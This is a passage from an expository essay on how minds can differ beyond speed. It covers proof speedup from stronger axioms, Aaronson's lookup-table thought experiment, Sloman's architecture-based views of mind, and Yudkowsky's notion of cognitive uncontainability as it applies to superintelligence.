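One can also write down particular statements with this property. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Peano arithmetic can prove that it contains no proof of a contradiction with fewer than a googolplex symbols, if only by checking every text shorter than that. Buss describes a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that if the googolplex is replaced by any number n, the shortest such proof has at least nᵋ symbols, where ε is some fixed number above zero. Even if ε were only 0.01, the proof for a googolplex would need at least 10 to the power of 10⁹⁸ symbols. Someone who accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the same statement in a few lines, because consistency means that it contains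 no proof of a contradiction of any length.

Two agents could reason equally fast, but one accepts only Peano arithmetic while the other also accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The second can prove some theorems in a minute that the first could not prove with all the matter in the universe, although the first could prove them in principle. This is the clearest example of a huge difference in ability between computable agents that is not due to speed.

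But the theorem guarantees only that some statements have this property, and the ones logicians construct to prove it are mostly about proofs themselves. It doesn't show how often a stronger axiom would help answer questions people care about for other reasons. A new axiom must also be true, because an agent that adopts a false one may quickly reach wrong conclusions. The weaker agent can also catch up if someone gives it the axiom and good reasons to accept it.

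New concepts can shorten proofs even without new axioms. Mathematicians often prove a general result, a *lemma*, and then use it repeatedly. Removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by a tower of powers like those in the lower bound for the six-state busy beaver. *truth and speedup* investigates whether adding the concept of truth to a theory of arithmetic allows shorter proofs of ordinary arithmetical theorems. An agent good at inventing concepts could therefore reach results that others would never reach by working longer with their existing concepts.

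### How a mind is organised

Two agents can also give identical answers while working differently. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible beginning of a conversation and what a particular person would say next. If no conversation contains more than 10²⁰ bits, the table is finite, so a program could pass for that person by looking up each reply. The table would need around 2 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store in the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks no computer could converse like a person has to base the argument on limits of memory or time, because the task is computable.

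*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a pupil who has memorised her multiplication tables, which are small tables of this kind. If she had also memorised all the products of two- and three-digit numbers, she could look those up instead of calculating them. But a program small enough to fit in a brain could not store a reply to every conversation. Several philosophers have argued that such a program would need concepts and an ability to learn, and that it might therefore understand what it said, although the table would not. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but does not endorse it.

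The philosopher Aaron Sloman has long argued that Turing machines are the wrong starting point for a theory of mind. In *Beyond Turing Equivalence* (1996), he complains that the usual notion of computation is too general to explain mental processes, because many computations involve nothing mental. He wants researchers to classify minds by their *architecture*, meaning their parts and how these affect one another. Some parts may act like beliefs and others like desires, each able to change separately while influencing the rest.

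In *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002), Sloman also distinguishes ballistic from online control. Someone who throws a ball cannot change its course afterwards, while a driver keeps correcting the steering. A list of inputs and final outputs leaves out this difference. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) argues that ordinary concepts of mind already assume a certain architecture. If so, words such as "belief" might be a poor fit for a mind with a very different architecture.

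Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind …*, develop a similar view. They list seven features that Turing's model leaves out, including interacting with the world, running several processes at once, working in real time, and analysing one's own processing. None of these lets a machine compute an uncomputable function. Petters and Jung compare simple computations to bricks. Clay and concrete bricks are equivalent for building, but it doesn't follow that all houses are equivalent.

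They go too far in claiming that systems with these features cannot be reduced to Turing machines. If such a system's laws are computable, a Turing machine given a record of every input and its timing could work out what the system would do, but it could not respond in time. Two agents that get the same marks in an exam without a time limit might perform very differently in traffic. *The Myth of the Turing Machine* likewise objects to treating minds as the same whenever they are equivalent in Turing's sense, because what a system does is hard to separate from how it is built.

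These arguments establish that minds with the same computable powers can differ in more than speed, but a different architecture is not necessarily a better one. For example, in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, luccogzest describes some systems that are extraordinarily good with language but have little motivation of their own, and others that pursue complex goals with only modest reasoning.

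### Strategies that people would not recognise

A weaker agent may be unable to predict a stronger agent's actions or even recognise them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the reference site Arbital, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner within the game, but the beginner can still be sure that it will not knock the board over.

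An agent is most often uncontainable because it is more intelligent than the people trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. The Arbital article adds that a less capable agent may also surprise people if it searches among options that they rarely consider. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player is containable, because people can play perfectly too. Yampolskiy treats uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, but it is useful to separate them, because a beginner who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still confidently predict that it will win.

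An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if people would not recognise its strategy as a good one even after seeing it. The Arbital article gives the example of showing someone in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They might think of cooling a house with river water, but they would have no reason to expect this device to work, because they would not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive the compressor.

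The air conditioner example is persuasive because it doesn't require a superhuman mind. People in the eleventh century had much the same brains as people today, so a difference in knowledge alone can make a strategy unrecognizable. But for the same reason, it is not a very good example of a difference between kinds of mind. A patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to an eleventh-century scholar, probably within a few years.

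*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides about whether a superintelligence would have strategies of this sort. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often been surprised by new ways to influence it. Every earlier generation was wrong to think it knew all the important laws of nature. On the other hand, people know some domains very well. For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. How uncontainable an agent is therefore depends on the domain as well as the agent.

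The article leaves open the harder question of whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. It sets aside the trivial sense in which people could simulate a mind that understood these methods.

### Resources and knowledge

Sceptics can fairly reply that all these differences are still differences in resources and knowledge. People can write down and teach algorithms, axioms and the physics of refrigeration, and can extend their memories with paper and computers. Some sceptics therefore say that a superintelligence would only be better equipped than people, just as a crane lifts heavier loads than a person but is still only lifting. On this view, minds that could merge their memories would be doing what human teams already do, but more easily. Some also doubt that an answer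 would count as intelligent if nobody could ever explain it to people.

That last doubt seems misplaced, because people can test whether a medicine works without knowing why it works. The rest of the reply is stronger. Teaching can close most known huge gaps between human groups or methods, and a person who learns the n³ method gets its full benefit. But a difference in resources can still be large and hard to remove. Chimpanzees also differ from people in resources, such as the size and organisation of their brains, and no teacher or notebook has enabled a chimpanzee to understand the physics of an air conditioner.

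Better tools may narrow the gap between people and a superintelligence without giving people the same understanding. A proof checker such as Coq can verify a long proof even if no one can keep the whole argument in mind. If other programs also choose the axioms, invent the concepts and find the proof, people can still use the result, but the programs will have done most of the thinking.
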